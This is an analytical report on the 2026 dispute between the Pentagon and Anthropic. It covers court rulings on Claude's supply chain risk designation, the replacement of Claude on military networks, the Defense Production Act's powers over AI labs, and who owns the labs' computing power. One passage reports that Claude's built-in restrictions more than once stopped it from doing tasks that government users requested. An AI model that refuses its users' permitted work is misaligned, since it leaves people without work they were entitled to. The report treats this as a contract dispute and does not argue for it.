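The California judge, Rita Lin, held that the first law covers secret attacks on a system, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, including seriously considering milder measures, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She had already suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders in March. But she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

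Katsas, joined by Rao, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), ruling that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" its product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic does so when it trains restrictions into each new version of Claude. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the reasoning in detail.

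Anthropic's restrictions had also stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks government users requested, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin had been unimpressed by such evidence, including the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The orders in the two rulings are therefore compatible. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and from work contractors do for it, while civilian agencies may buy Claude.

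The courts' constitutional views are much harder to reconcile. Lin pointed to the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and to a government filing that said Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract. In her view, Anthropic's refusal to sign could not by itself explain the punishment. The D.C. Circuit decided that it could, because the Pentagon considered the missing contract term essential. The courts may have differed partly because Lin's case included the government-wide ban and the boycott, which reached far beyond military systems, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

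Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, since nothing was urgent, while the D.C. Circuit thought a later hearing was enough. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, and Hegseth rejected the company's objections on June 3.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean deliberate and deceptive interference, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

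Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with her. He criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind. The majority's reading does seem very broad. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any lab could meet the definition if the Pentagon wanted to use it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings that favored the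 executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The war probably helped the government in court. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict". Courts would presumably be at least as reluctant to intervene during a war with China.

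### How long did the replacement take?

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed it from its systems and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders had called for firewall blocks. These agencies were only switching Claude off, which is much easier than replacing it. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

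The Pentagon had to keep its systems running during the change.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the ban | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban; OpenAI agrees to supply classified networks |
| March 5 | 6 | The Pentagon orders removal within 180 days |
| May 1 | 63 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
| Probably by mid-July | Under 140 | Maven has moved to other models |
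| September 1 | 186 | The 180 days end |
| September 10 | 195 | About 90 percent of the classified work has moved |
| September 30 | 215 | Michael's target for finishing |

The date for Maven is an estimate based on Michael's remark on September 10, reported by Vincent, that the work there had moved "months ago". This suggests it moved at least two months earlier, which would fit the February forecast that removing Claude would take at least three months.

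By Michael's figures, the Pentagon missed its 180-day limit and would finish about a month late even if it met his new target. It is unclear whether it met that target. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude, which fits Michael's schedule. But Sankar would know most about systems that use Palantir's software, and Maven had already moved off Claude by then. A few smaller classified systems could still have been using Claude.

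Michael also told reporters that the new models were better. He said Maven's users preferred recent versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had a clear incentive to say so, and the comparison may have been unfair to Anthropic. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude while it was removing the old one, so users may have been comparing a new version of ChatGPT with an older version of Claude.

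### What do those seven months measure?

The replacement times measure how long it takes to swap one model for another in existing systems. Most of the slow work was done before the ban. Palantir's secure platform was already running, and the replacement labs had Pentagon contracts they could amend.

The new models still had to reach the secure networks and pass the Pentagon's tests. Engineers also had to rewrite the instructions that programs send to the model, because a prompt that gets a table of ship positions from Claude may get three paragraphs from Grok. An analyst's tool built to read a table could then fail or, worse, misread the answer.

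The Pentagon could probably replace a model faster in an emergency. Claude kept working throughout this transition, so a month's delay wouldn't have left anyone without a tool. If the Pentagon had found a dangerous flaw in Claude, it could have switched the model off within a day and assigned its best engineers to the most important systems first. Those systems might have been running again in weeks, and the others much later.

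The seven months are a poor guide to how long it would take to add capacity. Suppose Claude had been serving 10,000 people at a time on classified networks. Moving them to ChatGPT and Grok would change the Pentagon's suppliers but not how many people it could serve. Serving 100,000 at a time would require many more secure servers.

Replacing Claude also required little research from the labs. They supplied models they had already trained, some of them adapted for the military, and none is known to have postponed its next model to help. Neither the Pentagon nor the labs have said how many engineers worked on the replacement, so the episode is weak evidence of how quickly staff could move to military work.

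The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because three other frontier labs were willing to take its place. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all kept the same two bans, Hegseth would have had to compromise, use open-weight models, or try to force a company to cooperate. Michael called it a mistake to have depended on one model, whoever made it, and classified users now have several. The next replacement should be quicker because the alternatives will already be running.

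### Why did the government want Mythos?

The government was already interested in Anthropic's next model while the Pentagon was removing Claude. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and senior White House officials had "productive and constructive" talks on April 17 about working together. The court also noted news reports from around the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. When Lin ruled in late August, the government was still discussing possible uses with the company.

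The NSA's interest is the most surprising because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the designation, so the NSA was reportedly adopting a model from a supplier that its own department had formally excluded. It is unclear how the NSA reconciled this with the designation.

Lin took the talks as evidence that officials didn't really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. A supporter of the ban could answer that finding weaknesses in software is very different from planning strikes. Anthropic's two restrictions have nothing to do with cyber defense, so an agency could use Mythos for it without settling the dispute. The agency could also test the model on isolated computers, where a hidden flaw would do less harm.

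Both explanations are plausible, but either way the ban weakened quickly once Anthropic had Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking that the government badly wanted. Agencies came back to Anthropic within about seven weeks of Trump's order that the government would never do business with it again. In a war with China, the Pentagon would probably find a way to use an excluded lab's model if it were clearly the best for an urgent task. A designation by the defense secretary is also much easier to reverse than a shortage of secure servers.

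### Did the refusal slow the military?

There is a strong case that Anthropic's refusal barely mattered. The military never had to stop using Claude before it had a replacement. It struck thousands of targets in Iran during the transition, and Maven's users ended up with a choice of models. Amodei had also offered to help make Anthropic's departure orderly.

The Pentagon arguably also lost more than six months of work to the dispute in the middle of a war. Engineers who were moving Maven to new models could have improved it instead, perhaps by adding the checks for outdated intelligence that Palantir built only after the Minab school strike. Officers had to learn how new models fail while using them in combat. These setbacks are hard to measure, and Michael would have little reason to publicize them.

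Much of that delay and expense came from the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic rather than from Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude for everything except the two uses it banned. The Pentagon could have kept Claude in Maven, added OpenAI's and xAI's models, and used those for anything Anthropic prohibited. That would have ended its dependence on a single lab with far less disruption. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of checking every possible use of Claude, but the break also involved plenty of both.

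The refusal did little damage to the war effort because the Pentagon had working software, time to replace it, and other labs willing to supply the replacement. A refusal could do much more harm if the military needed something it didn't already have. If a lab declined to train a new model for the Navy, for example, the Navy would have no existing copy to use while another lab trained one, which might take many months.

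### What did refusing cost Anthropic?

Anthropic told the district court that if all the government's measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a rival's model for a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

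Anthropic has lost much less than that so far. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, and the government cited reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Losing the direct contract also cost little, since the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million at signing.

Anthropic may lose more business because of the September ruling. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require contractors to stop using them for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but a firm with 500 programmers might find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody had used it on a military project.

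CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group, argues that the ruling counts more kinds of conduct as supply chain risks and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic warns in its petition that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which were supplying the replacements for Anthropic's models, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

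Ordinary competition could explain why all three of the other labs signed, and the dates only partly support the idea that they feared the same treatment as Anthropic. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the ban, and OpenAI was already negotiating. Google signed its classified agreement two months after the ban, when it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but it was also giving up a valuable opportunity by waiting.

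A lab can apparently still turn down a project quietly, or negotiate technical controls, with little penalty. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in the same month that Hegseth threatened Anthropic, and suffered no known punishment. OpenAI kept control of its own filters. Anthropic, by contrast, refused a contract term that Hegseth wanted from every supplier, and argued about it in public.

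Anthropic gave up its Pentagon work but didn't prevent the military from using AI in the two ways it opposed, because the replacement contracts permit at least some of those uses. In a future war, one lab's refusal may protect its principles and its staff's conscience, but it will seldom change what the military can do while competitors offer a similar model.

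## Which laws could compel a lab to put military work first?

Anthropic's refusal did little to hinder the military because other labs would supply a substitute. If no lab were willing, or the willing ones had no spare capacity, the government could try to compel a company. The main law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but chose the supply chain designation instead, so the courts didn't have to decide what the government can require of an AI lab under the DPA.

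### Two powers in Title I

The DPA's power to compel companies is in Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, divides that power into two parts that do very different things.

The first part, priority, lets the government require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. The Pentagon routinely uses these "rated orders", including for software and IT services. For an AI lab, a rated order would put military requests ahead of other customers' requests for the same product.

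The second part lets the president require a company to accept a contract it can fulfill. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. In the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whom Rozenshtein quotes, has documented that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. Nobody knows how today's courts would limit it.

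President Biden had already applied the DPA to AI, in a since-rescinded order that required labs to report on their training runs and safety tests. That makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all. But Biden relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information, a much milder demand than military work.

### How would a rated order for model access work?

If the Pentagon wanted a lab to serve 20,000 more military users on its unclassified service by March 1, an authorized Pentagon official could issue a priority-rated order without White House approval. The president has delegated his Title I powers over industrial resources to the Commerce Department, which lets other agencies, including the Pentagon, assign priority ratings to their own orders.

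Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a rated order to include a priority rating, a signature, a statement that the order is for national defense, and a delivery date, which cannot be "as soon as possible." There are two ratings, DO and DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders.

The lab then has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Emergency preparedness orders can set shorter deadlines, as little as 12 hours if the order is to prepare for an imminent hazard and six hours if the hazard has already occurred. An order to help cities cope with a missile attack would probably qualify for these deadlines more easily than an order for targeting software.

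By default, the lab must accept the rated order, even if it has already promised the capacity to commercial customers. It can't charge the Pentagon more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order. If it can't serve all 20,000 users by March 1, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

The lab may reject the order in a few cases, provided it treats its customers alike. Three could matter here:

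- The Pentagon won't meet the lab's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the lab does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The lab makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

All three apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so a lab that relies on one of them could lose it in a particular case.

The fines for disobeying are too small to influence a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a compliance guide from an American chip maker, lists a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both under the DPA. Under the Selective Service Act, which has its own rules on defense orders, the maximum is $50,000 and three years in prison. The prospect of prison might influence the lab's executives, and the government could also seek an injunction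 ordering the company to comply.

According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, expects a lab to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. During the war with Iran, though, the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with how the Pentagon gets its AI, so a lab could not count on quick relief.

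A rated order also affects the lab's suppliers. If the lab needs more servers to fill the order, it must place a rated order with its cloud company, which must do the same with its own suppliers. The rating continues "throughout the entire supply chain", according to the eCFR. That could help the lab get the secure servers that classified work requires, because the Pentagon's order would go ahead of commercial orders for the same equipment. But a rating doesn't much shorten the work of building and approving the secure system.

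The regulations also prevent the Pentagon from using ratings to stockpile, so it can't order more than it needs or demand delivery earlier than it needs. The services a company buys with rated orders can't include "contracts of employment", so a lab couldn't use its rating to hire engineers away from another firm.

### Three demands on a lab

The Pentagon's legal position depends on what it asks for. Rozenshtein treats priority access as settled law and analyzes two harder demands, both of which were possible in the dispute with Anthropic.

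| Demand | The government's best argument | The lab's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access to an existing model | This is an ordinary rated order | It can't meet the delivery date |
| The same model without usage limits | The product is the same, on different terms | The limits are part of the product, or of its regular terms of sale |
| A retrained model | The DPA covers developing critical technology | This is a new product, which the law doesn't clearly cover |

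A lab would have little chance of resisting the first demand, because it already sells its commercial model and the order changes only which customers it serves first. Such an order would matter most when the lab lacks the capacity to serve every customer. In peacetime, the Pentagon can usually buy what it needs without one.

Hegseth most likely had the second demand in mind. The government could argue that Claude has the same weights and abilities with or without Anthropic's two bans. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't offer anyone a version without them. It could also call the bans regular terms of sale, which the regulations let a supplier insist on unless Commerce directs otherwise.

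If a rated order failed, the government could try allocation, which the president may impose "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Bullock thinks neither side's argument is conclusive. Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

That reading of the text seems right, but it requires a broad interpretation of "conditions". Congress gave the president power to distribute scarce goods, and Claude was not scarce. The Pentagon already had a working copy and wanted to use it for more purposes. A judge could reasonably conclude that this was a contract dispute rather than an allocation problem.

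The government would also have to explain why it needed Claude so badly. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and also to compel it to supply the military, and that it is hard to argue that a product is both too dangerous to use and essential to national defense.

A demand to retrain a model is the hardest to justify. Baker notes that the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, believe the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. He doubts that the DPA goes that far, and argues that if Congress had wanted it to, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The government could reply that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and that retraining a frontier model might qualify.

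Courts have recently been skeptical of such arguments. Under the major questions doctrine, they doubt that Congress would use ambiguous words to give the executive a vast power, and the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The DPA is a stronger basis than the law behind the tariffs in one respect, because Congress clearly wrote it to direct industry. But this helps the government less as its demands go further beyond priority for an existing product.

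The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. A DPA order to a lab would have a stronger legal basis, since the FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A lab could also argue that training decisions are protected speech, and that the government may not force it to build a model that expresses values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled that question.

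In a war, the government might prefer to avoid this legal fight even if it expected to win, because a court can order a company to retrain a model but would have trouble telling whether its researchers had done their best. A court could much more easily check whether the company was running an existing model for more users.

### Do military contracts weaken a lab's right to refuse?

A lab may reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. A lab that already sells a military version of its model therefore seems to have given up part of that defense. This is an inference from the regulations, and neither Rozenshtein nor the experts he quotes make the argument.

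One hypothetical lab sells only a commercial chatbot. Another has also spent a year supplying a version trained to work with classified documents, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

If the Pentagon orders more access to the commercial chatbot, neither lab can say that it doesn't supply one, so the military contracts make no difference. If it orders a model that handles classified documents, only the first lab can say it has never made one. If it orders a new model to find submarines, both labs can object, but the second lab's objection would be weaker if it had already fine-tuned prototypes for the Navy, because it would already be providing at least some custom training as a service.

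Contracts could weaken the argument about terms in the same way. A company can insist on its regular terms of sale, but xAI, Google and OpenAI have already sold to the Pentagon for any lawful use, so they would find it hard to claim later that such terms were not regular for them. OpenAI could still point to the surveillance and weapons clauses in its contract, and Anthropic could say that it has never sold Claude for the two uses it bans. A lab that negotiates limits in peacetime may therefore still be able to argue that those limits are part of its regular terms.

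There are two good reasons to doubt that any of this would decide a real case. The first is that Commerce can override the grounds for refusal. If FEMA's broad reading of the DPA is correct, Commerce could order the first lab too to build a classified version, and the lab's lack of military contracts would only slow the work. If Baker's narrower reading is correct, Commerce can't use a regulation to claim a power Congress didn't grant, and the lab's past sales would matter much more.

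The other reason is that a lab might stop selling the product. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026, and it is unclear how long a company still counts as supplying a product after discontinuing it. The regulations have a two-year test, but it applies only to things a company makes for its own use. Anthropic would also have to treat its customers alike, so it could hardly refuse the Navy a model it was supplying to the National Security Agency.

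The argument therefore seems plausible for military versions that a lab already makes, and weak for anything that needs new research. Existing contracts affect the paperwork more certainly. If the Pentagon amends an unrated order to add a rating, the supplier must give that order priority from the day it receives the change. Under a contract that lets the Pentagon place orders as needs arise, each order can carry its own rating. But a rating covers only what the Pentagon has ordered, and it has not ordered a large amount of computing power in any of the published contracts.

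### Could the government take chips from training?

Labs may use far more compute for research than for serving customers, so a government short of capacity would look to research compute first. Title I offers four ways to get access to that compute, none of which has been tested for AI.

The most obvious option is a rated order for computing power. A lab that trains its own models could object that it uses its chips only for itself and has sold none of their capacity in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it sold, whichever is greater. Suppose a company rented out 10,000 of its 100,000 chips and now has 200,000. It might have to accept orders for 20,000, because the 10 percent share it rented out would now be 20,000 chips.

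This rule would protect Anthropic better than Google, which both trains models and rents its chips to customers. A lab could also argue that it sells answers from its models rather than computing time. The regulations predate this business and don't settle the point.

The Pentagon might get the chips more easily by ordering inference. Suppose a lab with 80,000 chips for training and 20,000 for customers received a rated order that needed 30,000. The lab clearly provides inference, and it must schedule its operations to meet the delivery date if it can. It could hardly claim it couldn't comply while 80,000 suitable chips were training its next model. The order wouldn't mention training, but the lab would have to delay its research or cut off customers, and would probably do some of both.

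The government could also bypass the lab by going to its cloud provider. Anthropic trains its models on chips that cloud companies own, and its contracts with those companies are presumably unrated orders. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with Amazon for 20,000 chips, Amazon would have to fill it first, even if it had promised those chips to Anthropic. The regulations require a supplier to divert items that are "ready for delivery" to someone else. They are less explicit about taking back a service the customer is already using, so a lab in the middle of a training run would have a better argument than one waiting for new capacity. In either case, the government would not need Anthropic's consent, so the company's quarrel with the Pentagon would be irrelevant.

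The last route is allocation. Commerce set standards for allocating materials, services and facilities in a 2014 Federal Register rule, *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* includes a section on mandatory acceptance of allocation orders. With this power, the government could in principle reserve, for example, a third of the country's AI chips for defense work, or forbid their use for certain products. The DPA's supporters promised something similar in 1950. A description from that year, quoted in Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, said the law would let the government cut "non-essential civilian goods" that used up critical materials.

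Before taking broad control of the civilian market for a material, the president must make two findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the military can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting normal civilian distribution and causing "appreciable hardship".

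A president can make these findings quickly. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) is less than two pages long. In it, Trump made both findings on July 30, 2026 for critical minerals that can be recovered from scrap and waste, and told the Commerce Department to take "all appropriate action". If a war over Taiwan stopped chip deliveries, the same findings would be easy to support for AI chips. They would be harder to support for computing time, because the conditions refer to a "material" and a cloud company could argue that it provides a service.

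Allocation would be a much bigger step than a rated order, since it would affect every company that buys chips. Officials would have to decide which training runs were essential, which they have no recent experience doing. They would probably start with rated orders to a few cloud companies and turn to allocation only if those orders didn't provide enough computing capacity.

### Seizing a lab, or asking several to cooperate

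Title II of the DPA once let the government requisition property, and Congress added a power to condemn property in 1951. Title II ended on June 30, 1953, according to the notes in the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Taxpayers for Common Sense says Congress let the act's powers over wages, prices and labor disputes expire in the same reauthorization.

The government therefore can't use the DPA to seize a data center or take ownership of a model's weights. Some other laws do contain seizure powers. The Selective Service Act, for example, lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain defense orders. But that law was written for factories, and a government that seized an AI lab would still depend on the lab's employees to run it.

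Section 708 of the DPA, by contrast, lets companies make voluntary agreements to help national defense. Competitors that plan capacity together normally risk violating antitrust law, but Section 708 gives them some protection. Labs and cloud companies could use such an agreement to decide in advance who would serve which military headquarters if an attack destroyed a data center, or to share scarce secure servers.

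Hegseth can already arrange agreements of this kind, because Trump delegated the authority to him on June 11, 2026, in a determination published in the Federal Register (2026). Trump did so because of a shortage of munitions, which The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) attributes to the war with Iran. His findings emphasize missiles and fragile supply chains, but the delegation refers to national defense in general. Hegseth might be able to use it for AI, subject to the consultation and approval that the act requires, though a new finding about computing power would give him a stronger legal basis.

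The labs' existing ties would help most with agreements under Section 708 of the DPA. OpenAI has already agreed to join a working group with other labs, cloud companies and Pentagon officials. The group isn't known to operate under such an agreement, but its members could draft one before a war. An agreement that took four months to negotiate in peacetime would be of little use if the companies started on it after the fighting began.

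### Will the DPA still be in force?

Most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Section 2004 of H.R. 6500 extended them to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). On December 8, the House Appropriations Committee released another funding bill with its own extensions, announced in *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). A bill like that is an obvious place to renew the DPA again.

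Short extensions make a lapse more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Voluntary agreements could continue during a lapse because Section 708 of the DPA is permanent. Commerce also holds priority powers under the Selective Service Act, which should allow at least some rated orders for the military. If a major war began during a lapse, Congress could probably renew the DPA within days.

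A pending bill, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would give the DPA a longer renewal, to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a similar amendment that the bill's supporters had prepared for the annual defense bill.

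The bill would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Current law lets him use it whenever he considers that necessary or appropriate for national defense. The bill would also raise the fine for disobeying from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the text published by Congress.

These limits would matter more in peacetime than in a war with China, when a president could declare a national emergency on the first day and then use Title I. They would have made it harder for Hegseth to threaten Anthropic in February 2026, a few days before the war with Iran, because he would have needed an emergency that the order would address. Even the bill's higher fine would be trivial for a frontier lab.

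### Pressure outside the DPA

The government can also pressure a lab by restricting its ordinary business. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on July 1. Losing its best products for 19 days would cost a lab far more than any fine under the DPA.

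No public evidence shows that the government used the June order to obtain military work from Anthropic. The order would also be an indirect way to compel such work, because export controls can stop a company from supplying a model but can't make it train one or reserve chips for the Pentagon. The order is still evidence that officials can quickly interrupt a lab's business, and a lab that had been subject to it might take the next request more seriously.

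The same month, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which labs would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

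Early access to new models could save the military time. Hegseth wants new models in military use within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon could start testing 30 days before release, it would have about 60 days to meet that deadline. How much early access the Pentagon gets is unclear, and such access doesn't give it the right to use a model in operations.

The framework also gives officials a regular opportunity to ask for favors. A lab waiting to release a model has a strong reason to help, even if nobody mentions military work. Baker similarly thinks the DPA can produce results through consultation, without anyone invoking it. In a war, a lab would face that pressure along with export controls, possible exclusion from government systems and the possible loss of its best chips to a rated order placed with its cloud company. Most labs would probably negotiate before the government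 used any of these measures, and they would have the most room to bargain over retraining and new research, where the government's legal powers are weakest.

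## How much of the labs' computing power do these ties reach?

The Pentagon's ties with the labs give it a small amount of inference capacity, much of it on secure servers that belong to cloud companies. No publicly known agreement gives it any of the compute the labs use for training. To get much more in a war, the Pentagon would have to approach the owners of the chips, which are often companies other than the labs.

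### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, has estimated how much compute five leading labs use for research, training and inference. The table gives the middle estimates from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so that labs using different chips can be compared. The estimates are uncertain, and the true figure for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

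| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google; also SpaceX and CoreWeave since 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, with some rented from other companies |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

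OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion from 2027 to 2031 and Amazon $38 billion over seven years for computing power, according to Capacity. Anthropic's largest known site at the end of 2025 was Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

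Anthropic wants to depend less on its suppliers, some of which are also its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners would provide the land, power and buildings for data centers set up for the company. Anthropic would still lease the compute from them, for $125.2 billion over five years.

A lab that rents its chips still normally decides how to use them. Anthropic has software that assigns work to different types of chips across several clouds. It may have less control over the chips that run Claude for customers who buy it through a cloud company's own service, and may be unable to switch them to research. These chips accounted for roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

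### Why might the government go to the cloud company?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All except Meta signed the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had signed "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS" as well as labs to avoid relying on one supplier, according to DefenseScoop.

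Colossus 1 shows how the government could bypass a lab. SpaceX owns the data center and rents it to Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded. SpaceX also has its own agreement with the Pentagon and supplies the military with Grok. If the Pentagon wanted 100,000 more chips to run Grok on unclassified work, it could ask SpaceX to take them back from Anthropic. SpaceX would probably refuse a request, because its deals with Anthropic are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. A rated order would be much harder to refuse, and Anthropic might be able to contest it only in court.

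Cloud companies already run copies of the leading models for their customers. If the government diverted chips to run an existing model, the cloud company would need the lab's permission, but it could do most of the work with little help from the lab's engineers.

The cloud companies would have a strong financial reason to resist giving Anthropic's chips to the military. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the coming years, even if it doesn't use the capacity. But Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver, and it would presumably try to withhold payment from any supplier that gave its chips to the military. The suppliers would want the government to cover the lost payments.

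The government might also be wiser to take chips from other users than from the frontier labs. Epoch thinks the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which ads and posts people see. In a long war with China, the government would presumably want the labs' next models soon, and delaying an improvement to ad ranking would do it much less harm than delaying those models. Converting compute to military use might therefore involve the labs less than converting models or staff would.

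### Where do military requests run today?

A soldier's question to ChatGPT usually goes to different servers from a civilian's. Amazon has three kinds of cloud region for the US government. GovCloud, which opened in 2011, handles sensitive unclassified work. The Top Secret region followed in 2014 and the Secret region in 2017, and Amazon has since added a second region of each kind. Amazon calls its first Top Secret region "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks, so an engineer can't assign it spare chips from a commercial data center by changing a software setting.

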